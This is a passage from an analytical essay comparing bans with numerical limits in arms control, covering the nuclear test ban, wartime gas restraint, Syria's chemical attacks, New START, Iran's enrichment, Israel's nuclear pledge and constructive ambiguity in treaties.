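"Zero yield" is slightly misleading, because some atoms split in a subcritical experiment too. Britain's statement of September 1995 rejected any test explosion involving a release of nuclear energy, "no matter how small", which is stricter than the line at k = 1 if taken literally. That line still marks a real difference in kind, but outside observers may be unable to tell a subcritical experiment from a very small hydronuclear one.

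The distinction also let the nuclear powers do useful work just short of the line. In November 1995, three months after Clinton's announcement, the US Department of Energy said it would begin subcritical experiments with small amounts of weapon-grade plutonium. Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticised the plan. Indonesia had proposed banning all nuclear weapon testing, including simulation, but withdrew the proposal in February 1996. A wider ban would have been simple to state, but inspectors could hardly have checked what every weapons laboratory was running on its computers.

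### Peaceful explosions

The treaty also bans "any other nuclear explosion" besides weapon tests, because a state could otherwise develop a bomb through explosions it calls peaceful. A nuclear device built to dig a harbour could also be used as a weapon, so a government that develops explosives for engineering learns most of what it needs to build a bomb. India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert in May 1974 and called the test peaceful, then carried out openly military tests in 1998.

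China nevertheless fought for an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions through most of the negotiations. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not give up a promising technology for ever. But the Soviet Union and the United States had both abandoned their programmes after finding few if any economic benefits and some worrying environmental effects. China proposed letting only the recognised nuclear powers conduct such explosions, under strict international monitoring. India then suggested adding any country that had already conducted one, which would have given India the same privilege as its rival, China.

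In February 1996 Iran offered a compromise under which four-fifths of the members could approve a peaceful explosion in exceptional circumstances. Several delegations liked it because they expected that no application would ever succeed. Campaigners pointed out that even a failed application could do harm, because a government would have to design the device first to show that the explosion would have no military benefit, and that work could keep a team of weapon scientists employed for years.

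Canada and China eventually found a formula that banned peaceful explosions but let China say that the question remained open. At a review conference, any member may ask the others to consider permitting such explosions. If every state there agrees, the members must still amend the treaty, and a single objection can block the amendment too. An exemption for engineering would have created regular occasions for nuclear explosions, much like the "nuclear dynamite" that Schelling had thought could wear away the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons.

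### The price of a line at zero

Zero is the clearest limit to set, but also the hardest to monitor. As an explosion gets smaller, its seismic signal becomes harder to distinguish from those of the many small earthquakes and mining blasts. A government can muffle the signal further by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that American scientists recently blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to mimic a decoupled nuclear test and learn how to detect one.

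The treaty allows short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but only once it has entered into force. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, said in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that very small explosions might escape detection without such inspections. Even if the monitoring network picks up a faint signal, its analysts may be unable to tell whether the source was nuclear.

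For explosions above about 500 tonnes, roughly what the network can reliably detect, a complete ban is easier to enforce than a 500-tonne threshold would have been. Analysts need to establish only that an explosion was nuclear. Under a threshold, they would again have had to measure yields, and with an error factor of two a lawful 400-tonne test could read as 800. Lawful tests would also have kept the test sites busy, which would have made unlawful ones easier to hide. For smaller explosions, a complete ban is much harder to enforce. A threshold would have permitted these, so other states could probably have seen most serious violations.

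How much the gap matters depends on what a cheat could gain from it. JASON's finding suggests that an established nuclear power would learn little about the safety of its existing weapons. A country developing new low-yield weapons might learn much more, and a newcomer could learn something useful from a test of a few tonnes. Most supporters of the treaty consider these gains modest compared with the tests it prevents. Critics give more weight to the possibility that one side will make these gains while the other abstains.

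### Accusations against Russia and China

That possibility now dominates the American debate. In 2019 the United States concluded that Russia had secretly conducted nuclear tests, though other experts contest this. In early 2026 the United States accused China of setting off a nuclear explosion of about 10 tons at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. Lederer reported that Russia and China both deny testing. Kimball described the seismic data on the 2020 event as inconclusive, and nobody has independently confirmed either accusation.

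A 10-ton explosion would have had about a fiftieth of the yield that the monitoring network can reliably detect, and would have been close to the limit that Russia wanted in 1994. Under that limit, China could have admitted a test and argued about its size. Zero yield rules out that defence, which reduces the legal question to whether a nuclear explosion took place, but the evidence needed to answer it is still missing.

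In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order confused specialists, because that department does not test nuclear weapons. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy tests them all the time in various ways. Some people expected the first American nuclear explosion since 1992, and others thought Trump meant missile flights. Later statements by the vice-president and the secretary of defence did not clarify what he meant.

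"Equal" is also hard to apply to a test that the other side denies. A US test that matched the alleged Chinese explosion might be undetectable to outsiders, while a large one would answer a disputed breach with an undeniable one. Russia has promised to respond in kind, and its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, repeated the warning in November 2026, according to the state broadcaster RT. In the slice model of salami tactics, the defender's response stops the slicing, but here a US response could end the restraint it was supposed to protect.

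American officials have also attacked the treaty. On 8 October 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, argued at a UN event that the monitoring system cannot verify a strict zero-yield standard. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that the American mission had advertised the event by calling the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Yeaw is right that the system cannot detect the smallest explosions. But the governments he accused of testing have denied it rather than claim a right to small tests, and they would have had less reason to do so if the norm were only an illusion.

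The treaty also has very wide formal support, with 188 signatories, and a 179th country recently ratified it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. But nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force are still missing, including Russia's, which it withdrew in 2023, so short-notice inspections remain unavailable.

Governments could improve monitoring without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. Instruments close to a test tunnel could pick up much smaller explosions than distant seismic stations can. In May 2026 France, Britain and the United States proposed talks among the five recognised nuclear powers on detecting "tests of any yield". Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration has also pushed for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. CNN reported that China had proposed exchanging visits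 to weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied it.

On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Chinese and American officials had met quietly earlier that year to discuss the testing allegations, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The presidents' joint statement set out no steps for managing nuclear risks, so it does not guarantee inspections of test sites.

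## Do qualitative limits hold better across the wider record?

The United States and the Soviet Union largely kept to an arbitrary limit of 150 kilotons, while nobody can settle the current accusations of violating the test ban's clear limit of zero. On other weapons, both bans and numerical thresholds have sometimes held and sometimes failed. So wording doesn't decide the outcome by itself, but it might still make a difference once we allow for other causes.

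### Gas in the Second World War

Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States all held large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War, yet none regularly used it on European battlefields. In his Nobel lecture, Schelling gave this as a second example of a weapon that people treat as different in kind, whatever the quantity. Eisenhower later talked of using nuclear weapons like bullets, but as far as anyone knows he never proposed using gas that way when he commanded the Allied forces in Europe.

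In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling explained why the limit on gas fell at zero; Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints the passage. The two sides could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only for defending forces, only in shells or only after a warning. Schelling thought some of these rules might have made sense and many would have been more impartial. But each side could only guess which rule the other would propose, and one failure to match might have ruined the chance of any limit. "No gas" was "simple and unambiguous", whereas "some gas" left open how much, where and in what circumstances.

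The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited the use of gas in war. Schelling did not think the protocol explained the restraint, but it gave both sides a ready-made rule they could choose to keep. The United States had not ratified the protocol but followed the rule anyway.

Fear of retaliation is the main rival explanation. Roosevelt warned in 1943 that the United States would answer any gas attack in kind. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts wrongly believed the Allies had them too. When Churchill asked his military chiefs in July 1944 to study a gas attack on Germany, they advised against it, partly because Germany could do the same to Britain. Moral revulsion is a much weaker explanation, at least for Germany, which was murdering people with gas in its death camps.

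Countries that had little reason to fear retaliation did use gas. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935–36, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, even though "no gas" was just as simple a rule in those wars.

This is consistent with Schelling's view that any understanding about gas was "enforceable only by threat of reciprocal use". On his account, the threat gave governments a reason to want a limit, and simplicity helped them settle on using none. The air war offers some evidence that simplicity had a separate effect. In September 1939 Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that their enemies did the same. But "military targets only" left room for argument about what counted as a target and how close to houses a bomb could fall, and crews often missed. A year later, British and German aircraft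 were bombing each other's capitals. Each side could retaliate with both bombs and gas, so fear of retaliation doesn't explain why only one of the two limits held. However, air commanders expected far more from bombing than most generals expected from gas, which would have slowed their own troops as well as the enemy's.

### A secret programme and a common chemical

The Soviet Union broke the sweeping ban in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Soon after signing it, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and secretly developed such weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the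 programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

The ban was qualitative, but outsiders could not see whether states were complying. The convention has no inspectors, and it permits work on dangerous microbes for protective or other peaceful purposes. A factory can grow bacteria for vaccines and for weapons in much the same equipment. A germ attack would have been easier to notice than a germ factory, and there is no good evidence that the Soviet Union used germ weapons in war after signing. Schelling's argument about tacit limits concerns acts that the other side can observe, so the Soviet programme is better evidence about treaties without verification than about limits in war.

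Syria is a harder case for Schelling, because its breaches took place in plain view. In August 2012 President Obama said that his red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". This loosened a rule of "none" to something closer to "not many". In June 2013 the White House concluded that Syria had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale, and responded by promising the rebels military support. Two months later, a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that autumn under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

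By April 2014 Syrian government helicopters were dropping barrels of chlorine on rebel-held towns. This was clearly illegal under the convention, which treats any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone uses it to poison people in war. But chlorine also purifies water, so Syria could lawfully keep it after inspectors had taken away everything else. Most of the attacks killed few people or none, which made each one easy to overlook amid the rest of the war.

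Proof also came slowly. Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons took until August 2016 to blame the government for one of the April 2014 attacks. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base after a sarin attack in 2017, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018 after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma. Syria's government denied using chemical weapons until it fell in December 2024. Chlorine is at the edge of what most people picture as a chemical weapon, and the government used it repeatedly in small amounts. So a state can use salami tactics even against a ban with a precise legal definition.

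### New START's three numbers

The United States and Russia had more success with three numerical limits that had little significance outside their own negotiations. The New START treaty, signed in 2010, applied these limits to their long-range nuclear forces from February 2018. The table compares the limits with the totals each side declared in September 2022, when they last exchanged full figures.

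| What the treaty counted | Limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 659 | 540 |
| Warheads on them | 1,550 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 800 | 759 |

Russia was one warhead below its limit, and the United States had exactly as many launchers as the treaty allowed. Neither could have stayed so close to its limit without a reliable way of counting. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. On some of these inspections, inspectors chose a deployed missile and counted its warheads. Suppose one side had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles. Inspectors who picked ten missiles a year at random would have a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one of the altered missiles in the first year, and an 88 per cent chance over two years.

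The numerical limits still needed definitions. The treaty counted every bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. The United States also converted 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52s so that they would no longer count. Russia said it could not confirm that the conversions were permanent, and accused the United States of exceeding the limit of 800. The two countries disagreed about what counted as a launcher, much as the test-ban negotiators had argued over the definition of an explosion.

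Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would still respect the limits. The State Department later judged that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but could no longer check. The treaty expired in February 2026.

New START's success is less impressive than it looks because the treaty required little of Russia. When it entered into force in 2011, Russia had only 521 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,537 warheads on them, so it already met two of the three limits. The 150-kiloton limit may have held for a similar reason.

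### Iran's enrichment, step by step

Iran had stronger reasons to go beyond its limits. In a 2015 deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, it agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years, in exchange for relief from sanctions. It also agreed to hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use. President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. A year later, Iran began to abandon its commitments in stages.

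On 1 July 2019 Iran announced that it had passed 300 kilograms. A week later the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, verified enrichment above 3.67 per cent. Iran put the level at about 4.5 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019). The Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief* described the breaches as calibrated pressure and reported no sign of a race to build a bomb. The European parties urged Iran to stop and said they were considering their next steps. Russia and China pointed to American sanctions, and the White House said it had been a mistake to let Iran enrich at all.

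By January 2020 Iran no longer observed any of the deal's key operational limits, according to SIPRI. It next raised its enrichment level a year later. Davenport (2021), in *Iran Enriches Uranium to Higher Levels*, reported that Iran started enriching to 20 per cent on 4 January 2021, under a law that parliament had passed over President Rouhani's objections. Britain, France and Germany had warned a month earlier that this would endanger the deal. Joe Biden, about to take office, still planned to rejoin it.

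In April 2021, days after sabotage at its Natanz plant, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. In *Iran to start uranium enrichment up to 60%* (2021), the three European governments (the E3) expressed "grave concern" and saw "no credible civilian need" for it. According to Crisis Group, the White House called the announcement provocative but said it still aimed to complete the Vienna talks. SIPRI's *Why is Iran producing 60 per cent-enriched uranium?* (2021) judged the move largely a political gesture. Iran was producing only about a kilogram every five days and planned to slow down.

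The percentages understate how far Iran had come. Natural uranium contains about 993 atoms of uranium-238 for every 7 of uranium-235. Enrichment removes the uranium-238, and most of it is gone at levels that still look low. The last column below uses the standard formula for enrichment work and assumes that the discarded uranium still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

| Enrichment level | When Iran reached it after the deal | Uranium-238 atoms per 7 of uranium-235 | Share of the work towards 90% already done |
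|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | The agreed limit | 184 | 64% |
| 4.5% | July 2019 | 149 | 69% |
| 20% | January 2021 | 28 | 90% |
| 60% | April 2021 | 5 | 98% |

Going from 4.5 to 20 per cent took about a fifth of the total enrichment work, while going from 20 to 60 per cent took well under a tenth. A government that judged each step by the change in percentage would have worried more about the second step, even though it covered less of the work.

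The deal had a penalty for breaches that was meant to be nearly automatic. A complaint could reach the UN Security Council in about 35 days, and the old UN sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. But one of the parties first had to decide to see the procedure through, and the Europeans preferred to save the deal. They did not trigger the return of sanctions until August 2025, six years after the first breach. By then, as in the slice model, there was much less left to protect. On 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, according to Middle East Online's *IAEA says Iran's near-bomb-grade uranium stock grew before Israeli attack* (2025).

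The choice of a number was only partly to blame for this. Iran had accepted the 3.67 per cent limit in return for sanctions relief, which the United States then withdrew. A ban on all enrichment would probably have collapsed too, if Iran had ever accepted one. But the number gave Iran a convenient way to apply pressure. It could enrich to a slightly higher level, announce the increase, wait for an offer and promise to reverse it.

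### Two red lines for Iran

Israel had tried to stop Iran at a different number. At the United Nations in September 2012, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb and drew a red line across it. Kimball, Thielmann and Davenport (2012), in *Netanyahu's Iran Nuclear Timeline*, wrote that the line's meaning was not immediately clear, but took it to mean the point at which Iran had enough uranium enriched to 20 per cent to make one bomb after further enrichment, an amount experts put at 240 to 250 kilograms.

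Iran stayed below the line without halting production. By May 2013 it had made 324 kilograms, but had turned 142 of them into oxide for reactor fuel, leaving 182 kilograms as gas, according to *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (Davenport, Kimball and Thielmann, 2013). Iran could have turned the oxide back into gas, though experts thought losses might reach 60 per cent. Even then it would have recovered about 57 kilograms, for a total of 239, almost exactly at the line. With smaller losses, Iran would have crossed the line. Inspectors would probably have noticed the conversion, so the oxide provided some safety, but less than one would assume from counting only the 182 kilograms of gas.

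An interim agreement in November 2013 then required Iran to dilute or convert its whole stock of 20 per cent gas. Allison (2013), in *Did Obama best Bibi's red line?*, argued that Netanyahu, who had called the agreement a historic mistake, should have welcomed it by his own measure. The red line may have restrained Iran, or Iran may just have wanted reactor fuel and a deal. Either way, the drawing was too vague to use as a limit until experts attached a number to it.

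In 2025 the United States tried a qualitative limit with Iran, a ban on all enrichment. In April its envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested that Iran could continue enriching at a low level, but a day later he demanded that it "eliminate" enrichment, according to AFP's *Iran must ‘eliminate’ enrichment program, US envoy says despite earlier concession* (2025). In May he called enrichment "one very, very clear red line" and ruled out "even 1%" of an enrichment capability, The Times of Israel reported. There is a technical argument for zero, since even fuel at 3.67 per cent is nearly two-thirds of the way to weapons grade. A ban is also simpler to check, because any working enrichment plant is a breach.

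But Iran regards enrichment as its right under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises access to peaceful nuclear technology without mentioning enrichment. The Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment* called the demand for a ban on enrichment unnecessary for an effective agreement and untenable for Iran. The UN Security Council had already demanded, starting in 2006, that Iran suspend enrichment, and Iran had refused.

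American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025 halted enrichment, according to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026). Iran has not agreed to a limit of zero enrichment, and nobody can now verify its position. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

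A second war began on 28 February 2026. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June that gave them until 17 August to reach a nuclear agreement, and that they missed the deadline. In October Vice-President Vance asked Iran for "something meaningful on their enrichment capacity", which left observers unsure whether Washington still insisted on zero enrichment. Iran's foreign minister said in early December that his country would negotiate if it saw sincere intentions. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Tehran refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad.

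### Compliance with the laws of war

The political scientist James Morrow has studied a much larger set of limits, using data he built with Hyeran Jo on twentieth-century wars between states. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo 2006) records how each state treated each enemy on nine issues, including chemical weapons, prisoners and civilians, so a war between two states can supply up to 18 observations. Morrow and Jo rated each observation on five dimensions, including the quality of the evidence, and combined the ratings into a single measure of compliance.

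*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) reports that states have generally followed the rules on chemical weapons, that limits on attacking civilians have generally failed, and that the rules on prisoners have worked in some wars but not others. At first sight this supports Schelling, since the rule on chemical weapons is the clearest and has been followed most.

Clarity explains the rest of the ranking less well. Most of these rules are qualitative, including the ban on killing prisoners, which is at least as easy to understand as the ban on gas. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), Morrow found that compliance was lower on issues that gave individuals more scope to commit violations. A frightened or vengeful soldier can shoot a prisoner without orders, but using gas normally requires special munitions, protective equipment and a decision by senior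 commanders. A government that wants to comply can therefore keep the ban on gas more easily, and its enemy can be more confident that any breach was deliberate.

Reciprocity also matters. Morrow found that it was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified were more likely to comply, but ratification made no difference to the behaviour of non-democracies. Germany treated Western prisoners far better than Soviet ones, although the rule against killing prisoners was equally clear on both fronts. The New Rambler's *Gaming the Laws of War* presents this difference as the clearest illustration of Morrow's argument, because the Soviet Union had not ratified the treaty on prisoners, but Nazi racial ideology must also account for much of it.

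Clarity still matters, because reciprocity requires the two sides to agree on what counts as a breach. Morrow and Jo found that treaties strengthen reciprocity by clarifying this. Morrow's book opens with a case where the two sides had no such agreement. On the day Japan announced its surrender, officers in Fukuoka beheaded seventeen captured American airmen. An American raid had destroyed 22 per cent of the city's buildings two months earlier, and the officers acted under a Japanese law that treated air raids on the country as war crimes. The limits on bombing were so unsettled that Japan could cite the raids to justify breaking a much clearer rule about prisoners.

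### Do states ban only what they can do without?

A more basic objection is that states may ban the weapons they least want and set numerical limits on those they insist on keeping. Bans would then have a better record even if the wording had no effect. Neither the individual cases nor Morrow's data can rule this out.

Suppose there are 100 agreements, half on weapons that states hardly want and half on weapons they want badly. States break 10 per cent of the first kind and 50 per cent of the second, however the agreement is worded. Now suppose they use bans in 40 of the 50 agreements on unwanted weapons but in only 10 of the 50 on wanted ones, and numerical limits in the rest. They would break 9 of the 50 bans, or 18 per cent, and 21 of the 50 numerical limits, or 42 per cent. Bans would seem more reliable only because most of them covered weapons that states hardly wanted.

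The real cases fit this pattern fairly well. The ratings of military value below are rough and hard to make without being influenced by how each case turned out.

| Limit | Could others see a breach? | Value of breaking it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gas in Europe | Yes, at once | Low, because the enemy could reply | Held |
| No biological weapons | Hardly | High, in Moscow's view | Failed in secret |
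| No chemical weapons in Syria | Yes, though proof of who did it took years | High, against towns that could not reply | Failed |
| New START's limits | Yes, while inspections ran | Low | Held |
| Iran's limit of 3.67% | Yes, within days | High, as pressure for sanctions relief | Failed |

The value of what a limit restricts is a better predictor of whether the limit holds than its wording is. Verification is also a better predictor than wording, but only up to a point, because detection is useful only if someone is willing to respond. Inspectors caught Iran's breaches almost immediately but could do nothing about them.

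We can only test whether wording has an independent effect by looking at bans on things that governments wanted. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which continued despite a ban, counts against bans. The test ban counts in their favour, at least for larger explosions, since all five recognised nuclear powers stopped testing although their weapons laboratories wanted to continue. The tradition of not using nuclear weapons is better evidence, since American leaders several times considered breaking it when that would have helped them, but didn't. These two cases make it hard to dismiss bright lines as a side effect of selection, but both concern nuclear explosions, which are unusually conspicuous and frightening.

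The wording of a limit had a more visible effect on how states broke it. Iran told inspectors before each rise in enrichment and described the steps as reversible, and other governments could respond by bargaining over the level. The Soviet Union and Syria denied any violation, because no amount of anthrax or chlorine would have been acceptable as a weapon. Their denials left the rule unchallenged, but other governments then had to prove a breach before they could punish it.

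## When does deliberate vagueness help, and what does it cost inspectors?

A government can deny a breach more easily if the treaty never settled what counts as one. Negotiators sometimes leave a key word vague anyway so that parties who disagree can accept the same text, because insisting on a definition would leave them without a treaty. This is called constructive ambiguity, a phrase diplomats usually credit to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser.

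Negotiators who use constructive ambiguity know about the gap in a definition and have decided to live with it, unlike the parent in Schelling's story, who hadn't noticed that "in" the water needed a definition. Constructive ambiguity also differs from an unclear threat. Eisenhower left Beijing unsure whether he would defend Quemoy because the uncertainty might deter an attack. Parties to an ambiguous treaty often each have a fairly definite reading, and have agreed not to ask whose is right.

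### What governments gain

A vague term lets each government tell its legislature that it got what it wanted. The nuclear powers could all sign a test ban that left "nuclear explosion" undefined. Governments that have promised, in signed statements, to keep "human control" over AI in weapons can each decide how much control is enough.

Vagueness also protects secrets. A government that argues for a precise boundary hints to its rivals what it can do just short of that boundary. It may also have to reveal what it already owns to show that it complies.

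General wording can cover techniques that nobody has thought of yet. In 1960 Schelling noted that between two conferences on a test ban, someone had discovered a new difficulty in policing it. The ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention depends on a chemical's purpose, so it would cover a nerve agent invented tomorrow, which a list of forbidden substances would omit.

Governments collect most of these gains when they sign. The costs come later, when somebody has to decide whether a party is complying.

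### What an inspector needs

An inspector needs a test that another inspector could repeat with the same result. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, compare a duty to destroy 1,000 tons of a dangerous chemical with a duty to destroy "substantial quantities" of it. A state that destroys 500 tons has broken the first duty, but nobody can say whether it has broken the second, however accurately they weigh the chemical.

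An accuser therefore has to prove both what happened and what the word means. Suppose a government has an 80 per cent chance of convincing others that an act took place, and a 60 per cent chance of convincing them that the treaty forbids it. If these are independent, its chance of winning the case is 48 per cent. In the slice model, even a penalty that burdened the accuser little needed about a 70 per cent chance of success to be worth imposing. If the penalty works only when others accept the accusation, the same evidence would justify it under a clear rule but not under a vague one.

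Vagueness can hurt an innocent state too, because it can't show that it has complied with a rule nobody can state.

### What did Israel promise not to "introduce"?

In 1965 Israel assured the United States that it would not be the first power in the Middle East to "introduce" nuclear weapons. The meaning of "introduce" became urgent in 1968, when Israel wanted to buy 50 F-4 Phantom aircraft and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had just opened for signature. According to *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006), American officials thought the sale was their last good chance to get Israel to sign.

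Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, negotiated that November with Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador and later prime minister. Warnke's draft agreement would have let Americans check that Israel was keeping its pledge. Rabin answered that Israel had not come to Washington "to mortgage the sovereignty of the State of Israel", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He also objected to the word "inspect". Americans already went regularly to Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, but Israel called these trips "visits", because a visitor is a guest. Warnke offered to write "visit" instead. This settled little because he also wanted access to missile sites, and the existing arrangement covered only Dimona.

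At their next session, Warnke tried to pin down what "introduce" meant. Rabin argued that a country had introduced nuclear weapons only if it had tested them and publicly declared them. According to the National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT*, Warnke replied that the United States had never tested the Hiroshima bomb before using it. Years later Warnke told Cohen that Rabin's answer had made him realise that Israel already had the bomb, which Israel would not let inspectors see.

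Rabin and Warnke gave up on a joint text and exchanged letters, so that neither had to endorse the other's definition. Rabin repeated the old pledge. Warnke accepted it but wrote, in a letter reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* (1968), that "physical possession and control of nuclear arms" would count as introducing them. Rabin worried that this might imply Israeli agreement, so Warnke changed the last sentence of his letter.

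The Nixon administration tried again in July 1969, when Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, asked Rabin for an assurance that "non-introduction" meant non-possession. Rabin delivered his government's answer in October, and Richardson (1969), in *Israel's Nuclear Program*, told Nixon that it was "not directly responsive". Israel now defined introduction as "the transformation from a non-nuclear weapon country into a nuclear weapon country". Rabin added that this conformed to the language of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a device before 1967, so on a literal reading Israel could not become one, however many bombs it built.

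| What would count as "introducing" nuclear weapons | Who proposed it | What an outsider would need in order to check |
|---|---|---|
| Possessing and controlling them | Warnke, then Richardson | Access to weapons sites |
| Assembling a complete device | American officials in 1969, as a fallback | Constant access, because the last step might take only hours |
| Testing and declaring them | Rabin in 1968 | Seismic or other test data, and a newspaper |
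| Becoming a "nuclear weapon country" | Israel in October 1969 | Agreement on what the phrase meant |

The American position was less clear than Warnke's letter suggested. Joseph Sisco, an assistant secretary of state, thought Israel might keep every component at hand and leave only the final assembly and testing undone. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, said Washington could tolerate secret research if Israel signed the treaty and promised not to deploy weapons. An inspector would have found it very hard to tell that arrangement from possession.

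Washington had a way to enforce its own reading. It could cancel undelivered aircraft in "unusual and compelling circumstances", and Warnke had written that a breach of the pledge would qualify. Pentagon officials estimated a 75 per cent chance that a threat to cut off arms would produce assurances without a public confrontation, according to papers released with Richardson's memo. State Department officials feared that a threat would push Israel to build bombs faster. Nixon did not want to use the Phantoms as leverage, so Richardson could not threaten to withhold them.

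Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone on 26 September 1969, and no record of their talk has surfaced. Kissinger later reminded Nixon that he had asked Meir for "no visible introduction of nuclear weapons" and no test programme. Kissinger admitted he didn't understand how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons. He still recommended accepting Israel's wording because it gave the administration "a rationale for standing down", as Cohen and Burr report. The following February, Rabin told Kissinger that Israel did not intend to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

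The American visits to Dimona had not been much use, and they ended soon afterwards. Israel restricted the last visit, in July 1969, so tightly that the team could not make a full examination. Team members complained that Washington was unwilling to support an inspection in which they could "ask directly pertinent questions", according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). By 1975 the State Department was refusing to tell Congress that Israel had the bomb, although the CIA was convinced that it did.

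So the vague pledge failed by the American definition. But it did help keep Israel's arsenal out of sight, and both governments kept their public positions. Israel took care not to display its weapons even when it was in serious trouble in the 1973 war. American officials had worried that a nuclear-armed Israel would encourage Arab states to seek their own bombs. An undeclared arsenal may have put less pressure on those states than a declared one, though this is hard to prove. Cohen and Burr thought the arrangement had become a burden by 2006, because it exposed Washington to charges of a double standard and made it difficult even to discuss a Middle East without nuclear weapons.

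The arrangement probably lasted because Israel's conduct was much clearer than its wording. "No test and no declaration" is close to a bright line, and other governments can check it without entering Israel. The main doubt about Israel's compliance comes from a flash that an American satellite recorded over the southern oceans in 1979, which some analysts attribute to an Israeli test. A promise not to possess nuclear weapons would have restrained Israel far more, but only if inspectors had been allowed to verify it.

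### Tear gas "as a method of warfare"

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use riot control agents, such as the tear gas CS, but forbids armies to use them "as a method of warfare". CS rarely kills by itself, but American troops in Vietnam used it to drive enemy fighters out of bunkers and tunnels, where they were exposed to bullets and bombs. Soldiers under attack may be unable to tell tear gas from a deadlier gas, and may retaliate in kind. Schelling's objection to "some gas" therefore applies even to a mild gas.

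The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of riot control agents as a "method of warfare" but does not define the phrase. Since 1975 the United States has reserved the right to use these agents defensively in war to save lives, for example when rescuing a downed pilot or when attackers hide behind civilians. The Senate made keeping this policy a condition of ratifying the convention in 1997. Other members read the ban more strictly. A precise definition would have forced one side to give way over situations that rarely arise, so the vague phrase was probably worth having.

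A related gap has caused more trouble. The convention permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". It defines riot control agents as chemicals whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends, which excludes a drug that leaves people unconscious. But the word "including" implies that law enforcement covers more than riot control, and some governments inferred that the convention permits other chemicals too.

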